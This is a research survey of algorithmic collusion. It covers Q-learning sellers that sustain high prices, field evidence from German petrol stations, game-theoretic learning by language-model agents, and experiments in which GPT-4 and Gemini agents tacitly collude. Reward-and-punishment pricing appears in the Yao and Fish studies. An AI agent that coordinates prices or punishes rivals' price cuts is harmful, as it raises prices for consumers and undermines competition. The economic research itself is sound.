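To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each trained pair to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the seller 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. After a small forced cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting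 back to their old prices.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts. The other explanation is that the sellers failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If sellers learned to punish | If sellers failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove memory or foresight** | Prices fall to the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
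| **Compute the best reply to the rival's strategy** | Undercutting does not pay | Undercutting pays |
| **Show sellers what every price would have earned** | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |

Calvano and colleagues ran the first two tests. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. Sellers without memory also earned only slightly more than rounding would explain. Both results support the prediction that sellers without foresight or memory end up near the competitive price in a logit market.

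For the second test, they computed each seller's best reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing a best reply at the prices they reached, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much larger loss with similar learners, so how close Q-learners get to an equilibrium seems to depend on the details of their training.

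### Coupled estimates

In other settings, sellers without memory do keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their two Q-learners have no memory of past prices and keep experimenting at a constant rate. In terms of the pricing table, the process goes through four stages:

1. Both sellers price high and earn 10, so their estimates for the high price are accurate.
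2. Each occasionally tries the low price and earns 13, so its estimate for the low price rises until it overtakes the other.
3. One seller switches to the low price and the other soon follows. Both now earn 5, and their estimates for the low price fall quickly because they use it in nearly every round.
4. They rarely try the high price during this time, so their estimates for it still reflect the 10 they used to earn. Both return to it.

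Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices. No seller punishes the other, and each would earn more by pricing low throughout.

They approximate the process in continuous time, assuming that each round changes the estimates very little, and start both sellers with the same estimates. Their game has one parameter, g, which runs from 1 to 2 and measures how attractive cooperation is. The pricing table is equivalent to their game with g = 16/11, or about 1.45. Coupling can last if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), or 39% for the pricing table. At an exploration rate of 10%, their formula implies that sellers with suitable starting estimates prefer the high price 96% of the time.

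Coupling occurs because estimates for rarely used prices change too slowly. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by working out what each would have earned. This agrees with the result that full feedback leads to competitive prices.

### Matching by chance

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies even simpler learners, which compare the average profit each price has earned so far. It traces high prices to synchronicity, meaning how often the rival happened to choose the same price in the same round. Suppose the rival matched a seller's high price in a fraction h of the rounds in which the seller used it, and its low price in a fraction l. The high price has then earned 2 + 8h on average and the low price 13 − 8l, so the high price looks better if h + l is above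 1.375. If the rival matched 70% of the time in both cases, the averages are 7.6 and 7.4, and the seller prefers the high price even though the low price earns more in any given round, whatever the rival charges.

If the sellers choose independently, h and l add up to 1 in the long run, so the low price looks better. Whether prices stay high therefore depends on how much randomness the algorithms keep:

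- Two copies of the same deterministic algorithm always end up pricing high, since they make the same choice in every round.
- Algorithms whose experiments die out sometimes end up pricing high. If both sellers choose at random for one round and then commit to whatever looks best, they both commit to the high price a quarter of the time. With longer exploration, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues implies that this probability halves about every ten rounds in the pricing table.
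- Sellers that experiment at a constant rate never settle on high prices.

The last result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose sellers also experiment at a constant rate. The findings probably differ because the algorithms update their estimates differently. In a plain average, a new outcome for a rarely used price counts for more because there are fewer old outcomes to outweigh it. Estimates for rare and common prices therefore end up changing at similar speeds, which is the condition that removes coupling. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives each new outcome the same weight however rarely it has used the price, so its estimates for rare prices change more slowly.

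Constant experimentation also costs money, because the seller keeps trying prices it has good reason to think are bad. A seller that experimented less to save money would move from the third group to the second, where prices can stay high.

Coupling also requires sellers to change prices at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, sellers without memory did not keep prices high when one seller was unlikely to update its price when the other did, because they could no longer move between prices together. The paper relates this to petrol regulation. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change prices at the same time once a day, and most research links the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices public without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The comparison fits the simulations, but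 the two markets also differ in other ways.

### How long learners without memory take

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that high prices among Q-learners without memory are temporary in a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and markets where the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. They prove that sellers that experiment at a constant rate close enough to zero spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run.

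Their proof compares how easily experiments disrupt each state where learning could settle. It takes at least two simultaneous experiments to leave the competitive state, but learning can reach that state from any of the others through a series of steps that each need only one experiment. As experiments become rarer, simultaneous ones become negligible compared with single ones. Wang and Wu used a similar approach, but their result favoured collusion because their players choose strategies for the repeated game.

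Convergence can still take extremely long, because trying a bad price gives it a high estimated value. Suppose both sellers earn 10 a round from a high price and δ is 0.9, so each estimates the high price's value at 100. One of them then tries a very low price and earns 6. Charging that price for ever would be worth only 60, but Q-learning moves the seller's estimate for it towards 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, because the seller will return to the high price in the next round.

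These inflated estimates interrupt the price war that should lead to the competitive price. The sellers undercut each other until one reaches a low price and earns less than it estimated, and then both jump back to higher prices. Each time this happens, the seller corrects an estimate, so the sellers get closer to the competitive outcome even though their prices seem to keep repeating the same cycle. But further experiments with unprofitable prices inflate the estimates again.

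Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk in which each experiment can move the sellers one step towards the competitive state or one step away. Suppose the sellers start 20 steps from that state. If an experiment moves them closer with probability 0.3 and further away with probability 0.2, the formula gives an average of 180 experiments to reach it. Swapping the two probabilities raises the average to about 99,500. With one experiment every 100 rounds and a price change every ten minutes, the first case takes about four months and the second about 189 years.

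In their simulations, the time increased very rapidly as the discount factor rose. Preventing just one seller from trying unprofitable prices made the sellers move towards competition on average. When sellers learned what every price would have earned, they reached the competitive price even without experimenting.

Xu and Zhao also found limits to Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one experiment every 100,000 rounds, cooperation emerged only when g was at least 1.6, although the approximation predicts it for values close to 1. The pricing table has a g of 1.45, which is below that threshold. In the approximation, two identical sellers stay identical, but in practice one seller experiments when the other does not, so their estimates gradually diverge. Once both sellers price low, they rarely stop doing so.

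### Objections to the punishment explanation

The results for sellers without memory show that prices can be high without punishment, but they don't settle what happened in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, where sellers had memory. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the most detailed criticism of that experiment. It reduces the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, to identify every equilibrium. The three equilibria are always pricing low, punishing a low price forever, and win-stay lose-shift.

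Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended with permanent punishment, and 3.6% with both sellers always pricing low. The remaining 53% did not reach an equilibrium. Both sellers still priced high about 75% of the time, so punishment in equilibrium cannot explain all the high prices. The results support Bertrand and colleagues' theorem that Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift.

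Their second objection is that a forced price cut can produce what looks like punishment even if one seller could undercut freely. Suppose two sellers in the pricing table follow these rules:

- A prices low only after a round in which A priced low and B priced high.
- B prices low only after a round in which A priced low and B priced high.

A and B both normally price high. If we force A to cut its price, both price low in the next round and then return to high prices. A earns 13, then 5, then 10 again, instead of 10 in every round, so the cut is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.6. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could earn 13 in every round. Forcing A to cut its price would therefore suggest that punishment sustains the high prices, even though nothing deters B from undercutting.

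This shows that the price path after a forced cut is weak evidence, but Calvano and colleagues also computed best replies. Den Boer and colleagues respond that small losses relative to a best reply show only that the sellers are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. That seems too strong, because if both sellers charge clearly more than the competitive price and neither can gain by deviating, only the rival's reaction can be making undercutting unprofitable. Punishment therefore probably explains the high prices in the half of the runs that reached an equilibrium. Profits were almost as high in the other half, where at least one seller could have done better.

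A third objection is that learning takes too long. It takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, yet with a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 together make up less than 0.1% of a seller's discounted total. A higher discount factor would give later profits more weight, but in the two-price market, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. This contradicts the theoretical expectation that patience helps collusion. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the values to be learned become so large that exploration ends before the estimates reach them.

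Finally, they ask why a firm would choose Q-learning and compare it with Exp3, a version of Exponential Weights for sellers that see only their own profit. The table shows a seller's discounted profit with δ = 0.9999, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

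A seller earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever of the two its rival uses, but two sellers that both use Exp3 earn less than two that both use Q-learning. The choice of algorithm is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma. All four figures are above zero mainly because most of the available prices are above the competitive price, so even random pricing is profitable.

### Meeting a new rival

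Firms could avoid years of costly learning by training their programs in simulation. Calvano and colleagues tested this idea by pairing sellers trained in separate runs. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, a loss similar to the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. But as the sellers kept learning, the gain recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Calvano and colleagues conclude that training in advance may have some value.

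Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, are more sceptical. They trained Q-learners in nearly the same market, froze their strategies, and gave them new rivals or changed the market's demand and costs. Collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers often charged the competitive price. Further learning could restore high prices, but took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt it would be feasible in a real market. Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm cannot learn its customers' demand in a simulation, because it would need to know that demand to build one.

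These results fit the folk theorem, which allows many different equilibria. Each pair of sellers learns its own way to coordinate, and a strategy that works with one partner may look like a price cut to another.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could survive the change if sellers remembered only their own last price. They suggest that such sellers learn simpler patterns, which depend less on a particular rival. But a seller that doesn't observe its rival's price cannot deliberately punish a price cut, so these high prices are not tacit collusion in the sense used here. Eschenbaum and colleagues think the main danger is that firms will coordinate how they design their algorithms, since restricting the algorithms in the right way would make high prices more robust.

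Calvano and colleagues agree with their critics that Q-learners often keep prices high after long training together, and that much of this depends on which partner they trained with. They disagree about how much of the high pricing is due to punishment and whether real firms' algorithms would ever reach this outcome. Frick's faster algorithm weakens the objection that training takes too long, but not the objection that high prices may not last against unfamiliar rivals.

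### Trading algorithms

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both mechanisms in a single model in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated traders who have private information about an asset and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If the traders all place large orders, the price quickly reflects what they know and their profits shrink. Their combined profits are higher if they all place smaller orders, but each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

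When others did little random trading and prices reflected information only weakly, the traders learned price-trigger strategies. They held back until the price suggested that somebody had traded too much, then traded aggressively as punishment. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which punishment works only if players can detect deviations.

When random trading was heavy, the traders could not tell a deviation from noise and so could not punish it, but they still earned more than the competitive profit because they shared a learning bias against large orders. A trader that loses money on a large order through bad luck lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never discovers the mistake. If it is lucky instead, it places more large orders and soon corrects its estimate.

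### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024), who studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had detailed price data but no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

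In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised profit margins by 9% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not rise if only one did. If better demand forecasts explained the increase, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The pattern also agrees with the theoretical result that one suitable learner can prevent lasting high prices. Where both stations adopted, margins began to rise about a year later, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

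Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to adopt the software, so the study relied on differences in adoption that came from the brands' head offices. This helps separate the effect of adoption from the reasons for it, but doesn't show what the software did. Q-learners that punish price cuts, programs with coupled estimates and simple rules that match a rival's price could all produce faster responses and higher margins. Two stations might also have bought the same program from the same supplier. Xu and Zhao describe the evidence for algorithmic collusion as indirect. In simulations, researchers can distinguish these explanations by forcing a price cut or computing a best reply, but both tests require access to the programs, and the German data contain only prices.

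## Do language-model agents learn the way the theory assumes?

The pricing programs in these experiments follow explicit update rules, but a language-model agent usually has no such rule. Its parameters stay fixed while it plays, and it learns about its opponents from a record of past rounds in its prompt, which it processes again before every move.

A fictitious player would count the actions in this record, giving every round equal weight. It would form a belief from those counts and best respond to it. A language model might neglect some rounds, form the wrong belief from the others, or form the right belief and still choose badly. It could also do better than a fictitious player, because the full record contains patterns that counting misses, such as an opponent alternating between two actions.

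### Beliefs about whole strategies

The Bayesian theory of repeated games allows for such patterns. A player's belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game. After each round, the player multiplies each strategy's probability by how likely that strategy made the action the player just saw, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Fictitious play is the special case in which the player is certain that its opponent draws every action from the same distribution.

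*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who know their own payoffs and best respond to their beliefs about each other's strategies. Its theorem requires each belief to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. The players then eventually predict each other's play accurately, and their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) shows that play can stay far from every exact equilibrium.

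The two radio operators who keep jamming each other both alternate between the channels, but each is certain that the other chooses at random with fixed odds. Their beliefs lack a "grain of truth", because they give the other's actual behavior, endless alternation, a probability of zero. Suppose an operator instead starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the other alternates and a 99% chance that it tosses a fair coin each round. Ten rounds of alternation are 1,024 times as likely if the other alternates as if it tosses a coin, so after seeing them the operator would put the chance that the other alternates at 91%.

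### When acting on a belief makes it false

If both operators now reason this way, each expects the other to move to A next, so each chooses B. They jam each other again, and neither is alternating any more.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that this difficulty arises in a large class of games. In these games, players' beliefs cannot meet three conditions at once: the players can learn to predict any strategy that their beliefs cover, each player has a best response that its opponent's belief covers, and the beliefs cover a sufficiently diverse set of strategies. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) gives simple games with incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

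Nachbar's proof pairs each strategy with an "evil twin", an opposing strategy against which it is a poor choice once the player has learned to predict the opponent. For an operator that always chooses A, the evil twin is another operator that always chooses A. If the first operator considers this twin possible and can learn to predict its choices, then always choosing A cannot be optimal in every situation the first operator considers possible. With diverse beliefs, the same is true of every strategy that the other operator thinks the first might use.

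Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play. An operator that keeps choosing A while the other also chooses A harms itself as much as its opponent. Two operators that both predict and respond well never get stuck in this clash, so they don't need to be able to learn it. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, the evil twin gains from the clash, so the objection still holds.

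Norman also proves that players in repeated coordination games can start with a uniform belief over all strategies with recall up to some sufficiently long limit and still approach a Nash equilibrium, provided they know that limit. Nachbar's objection does not apply to the pricing table for a simpler reason, because the table has a dominant action.

Another way to get a grain of truth is to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other players use. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It also gives an example in which agents that don't know the game, or don't know that the others are Bayesian, fail to reach equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form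 (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach, but its players still have to share an oracle.

### Agents that sample a hypothesis

All these results assume that players best respond, at least approximately, but a language model samples its output at random. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) therefore models an agent that draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current belief, then best responds as if that hypothesis were certain.

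Take the seller that gives its rival a 67% chance of punishing price cuts, with δ = 1/2. A fictitious player with this belief always chooses to punish too, but Kang's agent does so only 67% of the time and otherwise prices low. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the expected loss from sampling is at most

1 − Σ p(k)²,

where p(k) is the probability the agent gives to hypothesis k. This is the chance that two independent draws from the belief would differ. It is 0.44 for the seller above, but only 0.02 for one that is 99% sure. Sampling therefore becomes harmless as evidence accumulates, whereas smooth fictitious play with a fixed temperature stays random.

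The theorem states that, with probability one, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game and stays close from then on. The measure of closeness gives little weight to distant rounds. Two patterns of play that agree for nine rounds and then differ completely are only 0.002 apart. Kang gives no limit on how long convergence takes, and the result for sampling agents requires that:

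- every agent observes all past actions;
- the game is outside the class that Norman found problematic, which includes rock-paper-scissors;
- each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponents, and the menu includes the ones they actually use;
- experience eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would lead the agent to a different decision;
- each agent carries out the plan it has selected.

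The menu is the most demanding part, because it has to contain the opponent's strategy. When the opponent also learns, that strategy is its whole learning process, including its starting belief and the way it samples, rather than a simple rule such as punishing a low price for ever. Kang follows Norman in requiring accurate predictions only along the path that play actually takes, but this still assumes much of the agreement between beliefs and behaviour that Nachbar questioned.

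Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move. If all agents do this and learn to predict each other, they end up at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which in the pricing table means low prices. Elif Akata and colleagues had proposed a prompt of this kind, asking a model to predict its opponent's action before choosing its own. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that this markedly improved coordination in repeated games. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) makes the same distinction for Bayesian players: short-sighted ones converge to an equilibrium of the stage game, and patient ones to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be different.

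High prices backed by punishment can also be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so agents that plan ahead can collude and still satisfy Kang's main theorem.

### Five games with one model

Kang tested the theory by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, play each other in five repeated games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second was a battle of the sexes, where players want to match but prefer different actions. In the third, two firms chose when to run promotions. In the fourth, a helper dealt with a recipient who could shirk, and in the fifth, a seller chose a product's quality before knowing whether the buyer would buy. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and each further round then had a 0.75 probability of taking place. Kang ran each version 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

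Each agent used one of three procedures. Some answered directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Others predicted the opponent's next action and then chose their own. In the third procedure, the model picked a description of the opponent's strategy from a menu, and an ordinary program simulated several replies and selected the best.

The first test counted a round as a success if the actions matched either the stage game's equilibrium or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three procedures scored 100% in every game, except that direct answers scored 0% in the quality game. Agents can pass this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting.

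In a harder test, Kang described one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The agents knew the payoffs in one version and had to learn them from noisy results in another. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which both players' actions matched that equilibrium.

| | Predict next move, payoffs known | Plan ahead, payoffs known | Predict next move, payoffs learned | Plan ahead, payoffs learned |
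|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the sexes** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 78.6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0 | 99.5 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| **Promotions** | 0 | 100 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| **Helper and recipient** | 0 | 99.5 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| **Product quality** | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

Direct answers scored 0% when the payoffs were known and at most 10% when agents had to learn them.

The theory predicts this split, but Kang chose the cooperative equilibrium for the successful agents and a program did the planning, so the model only had to recognise its opponent's strategy from a list. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can do this well enough to support cooperation, but it didn't test whether the model would find such an equilibrium by itself.

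In the promotion game, success meant tacit collusion. Both firms run promotions in the stage game's equilibrium. In the cooperative equilibrium they take turns, so one always charges the regular price, and a firm that breaks the pattern faces two rounds of price war. With known payoffs, the planning agents took turns in every scored round.

### From the record to the action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines how three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, turn observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions. In some of the games, the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, as fictitious play assumes. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate information about the opponent from the language models' internal activity.

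In Llama, after 15 rounds, the probes recovered the opponent's first and most recent actions most easily and those in the middle least easily. This suggests that the model does not treat all rounds equally. The probes still estimated the opponent's probabilities fairly accurately, and better than the models did when asked to state them.

The models also updated their beliefs less well as the game went on. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which choose A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. A Bayesian doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type each time it sees A, however late in the game. Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount at first but by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between the internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10.

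Turning beliefs into actions was a larger problem. In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own choice. Llama's choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. Responding to the probe's estimate would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. Writing the estimate into the prompt strongly affected the models' choices but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. The models also favoured particular action letters, regardless of what the letters stood for.

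Sobotka and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of an action, so these results mainly concern choices made without written reasoning. The models were also well behind the best current ones. Still, the results are consistent with Kang's, where performance rose sharply once a program took over choosing the action.

### What the agent tries to maximise

The theory treats a player's objective as part of the game, but a language-model agent's objective depends on how its prompt is worded. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using Gemini Pro agents that either bid for shares of a resource or chose how much to produce in a Cournot game.

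When told to maximise only their current-round payoff, the agents best responded and reached the stage game's Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When they weren't told the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and their behaviour became unstable.

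Yao and colleagues then used a prompt to tell the agents that they would all gain by lowering their bids together. Two agents with this prompt learned to do so and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. But the prompt was far from neutral, because it also included suggestions to signal with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish anyone who took advantage.

A two-agent Cournot run shows how such cooperation can develop. Each agent earned its quantity times the difference between 15 and the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, each earns 28.1. Both agents started at 5. One then cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. When the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the other raised its quantity to 5. The second agent returned to 3.75 after the first cut its quantity to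 2.5. Harrington defines collusion by this pattern of reward and punishment.

Yao and colleagues contrast this behaviour with Nash equilibrium, meaning the equilibrium of the stage game. Cooperation could also be an equilibrium of a repeated game with no fixed end, so their finding doesn't contradict Kang's theorem. If everyone knows which round is the last, credible threats cannot sustain cooperation. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The agents followed this logic only near the end, when one raised its quantity in round 9 and then played its best response in the final round.

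With more than two agents, cooperation depended on seeing what each of the others did. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to work out their payoffs and best responses. Yao and colleagues conclude, partly from the reasoning the model wrote out, that the agents care about fairness. That written reasoning is suggestive evidence at best, since the models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often described their own estimates poorly. Another possible explanation is that the agents needed to see individual actions to know whether anyone was exploiting them.

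### Regret

Low regret is a weaker requirement than forming Bayesian beliefs, and a learner can meet it without modelling its opponents. Against an opponent that chooses with fixed probabilities, the best response is also the best fixed action, so Llama, which covered 34% of the distance from random to optimal play, had about two thirds of the regret of a player choosing at random. These games were too short to show whether its regret would vanish in the long run.

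The way the prompt presents the game's history may affect an agent's behavior as much as the choice of model does. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies identical agents in repeated routing games, varying whether the prompt lists only the agent's own past actions or also the others', and whether it reports payoffs or regret. The definition of a conventional learning algorithm specifies its inputs, but two agents running the same language model can receive quite different descriptions of the same game. Yao and colleagues cite this study among several in which standard models behaved inconsistently, more like random players than strategic ones.

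Developers can also train a model to have low regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) analyses a very small version of the architecture behind language models, trained to minimise its regret. At one of the points where training can settle, the model carries out smooth fictitious play. Its step size is roughly proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, which corresponds to the falling temperature that makes smooth fictitious play a no-regret rule. This result links language models precisely to the older theory, but only for a single-layer model trained to minimise regret.

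Low regret and long-term planning can also conflict, as they do in the pricing table. In Kang's Prisoner's Dilemma, the planning agents that cooperated almost perfectly had an external regret of about 2 per round, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3.

### Fictitious play as a way of reasoning

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, built fictitious play into a system that prepares a strategy before a game starts, rather than asking whether language models already behave like fictitious players. The system has one agent for each player, and each agent writes a strategy in ordinary language. In every round, a language model summarises each agent's past strategies, and the other agents write new strategies in response to the summary. After four rounds, the system returns a summary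 of each agent's strategies.

The tests of the system used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and covered 13 games and negotiations. They measured a strategy's average score against strategies produced by other methods, and its lowest score against an opponent that revised its own strategy over ten rounds to exploit the one under test.

| Method | Average score against other methods | Lowest score against an adapting opponent |
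|---|---|---|
| **Single attempt** | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| **Repeated reasoning about the other players** | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| **Responding only to the latest strategies** | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| **Fictitious play** | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Fictitious play barely improved the average score over repeated reasoning about the other players, but it made the strategies 14% better in the worst case. Responding to an opponent's whole history could plausibly have this benefit, since a strategy that only beats the opponent's latest version may lose to an earlier one. The method helped most in games with chance or hidden information. In Nim, which has neither, it scored 0.485 against other methods, while a single attempt scored 0.601.

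It did particularly badly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where its worst-case score was 0.125. Agents that responded only to the latest strategies scored 0.469, because they soon settled on constant defection, which no opponent can exploit. Because of the summaries, more cooperative strategies from earlier rounds may have continued to influence later ones.

A written summary also differs from the frequencies in Brown's rule. If an opponent has used two strategies equally often, a fictitious player responds as if each has a 50% chance of being played next, but a language model might merge them into a compromise that the opponent never used. Shen and colleagues leave open how fast their procedure approaches an equilibrium and which one it would select. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) adapts smooth fictitious play to repeated negotiation, where an agent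 can neither count every possible message nor compute an exact best response.

### Which assumptions hold, and for how long

Whether a language-model agent fits the theory depends on the model, the prompt and any software around it.

| Assumption | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs follow the evidence** | Roughly, in early rounds, inside three open-weight models | In the same models by round 10 |
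| **The agent best responds in the current round** | Gemini Pro, when told to consider only that round | The three open-weight models, when told to reply with one letter |
| **The agent takes later rounds into account** | Qwen 3.5-27B with a planning program, and Gemini Pro with advice on cooperating | Qwen 3.5-27B without the program |
| **Regret vanishes** | A one-layer model at one possible end point of training | Not yet tested over long games in the three open-weight models |

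The results in the table don't support a general answer for today's strongest models, which can reason more before they act. The clearest pattern is that agents come closer to the theory when a prompt or program specifies the step the theory assumes, in which case a theorem may describe the designer's instructions better than it describes the model.

The experiments also kept the model and its instructions fixed during each run. Kang's theorem depends on this, because an opponent's learning process counts as a single strategy only if it never changes. In practice, a provider may update the model or the agent's owner may rewrite the prompt during a long interaction. Some training methods also change the model as it plays. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SPIRAL, in which two agents play language games while training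 continually updates all their parameters.

After such a change, the opponents face a different player but still have the old player's record. Suppose a radio operator has chosen channel A for 1,000 rounds and then, after an update, always chooses B. A fictitious player would need about 1,000 more rounds, or a week at one round every ten minutes, to consider B the more likely choice. Kang's agent might never adjust. After the first round, it would have ruled out the strategy of always choosing B, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. No strategy on its menu would fit the new record unless one switched from A to B at that point. The habit of giving extra weight to recent rounds makes a language model a poor Bayesian in a fixed game, but it could help the model adapt much sooner when its opponents change.

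## Do language-model sellers keep prices high?

Language models can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds in a simulated market where Q-learners took hundreds of thousands. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in this market, taken from Calvano and colleagues, for 300 rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, that would take about two days. On the paper's profit scale, each seller earns 22.3 a round at the competitive price of 1.47 and 33.8 at the monopoly price of 1.92.

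Before each round, a seller's prompt lists its unit cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also contains notes the model wrote to itself in the previous round. The model doesn't see the demand formula and can communicate with its rival only through prices. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the best price for a seller without competitors. When they erased its notes after every round, it found that price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

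The study compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore. The cautious prompt also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The aggressive prompt invited risky experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the cautious prompt, prices were sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the aggressive prompt, the average price was 1.69, and profits were about 55% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

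The extra hint about undercutting doesn't explain the difference, because agents given either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price usually sells more. Wording also mattered in auctions where an item was worth the same to both bidders, so that in equilibrium they should bid away all their profit. Each bidder earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed the benefit of low bids, compared with 0.6% when it stressed winning.

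In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the average profit was 27.2, 43% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, sellers or rounds. GPT-5.2 was less successful than GPT-4 at turning high prices into profit.

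### Fear of price wars

The sellers' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues found 239 mentions of a price war among 88,419 sentences about the sellers' plans. Of those 239 sentences, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from sellers with the cautious prompt.

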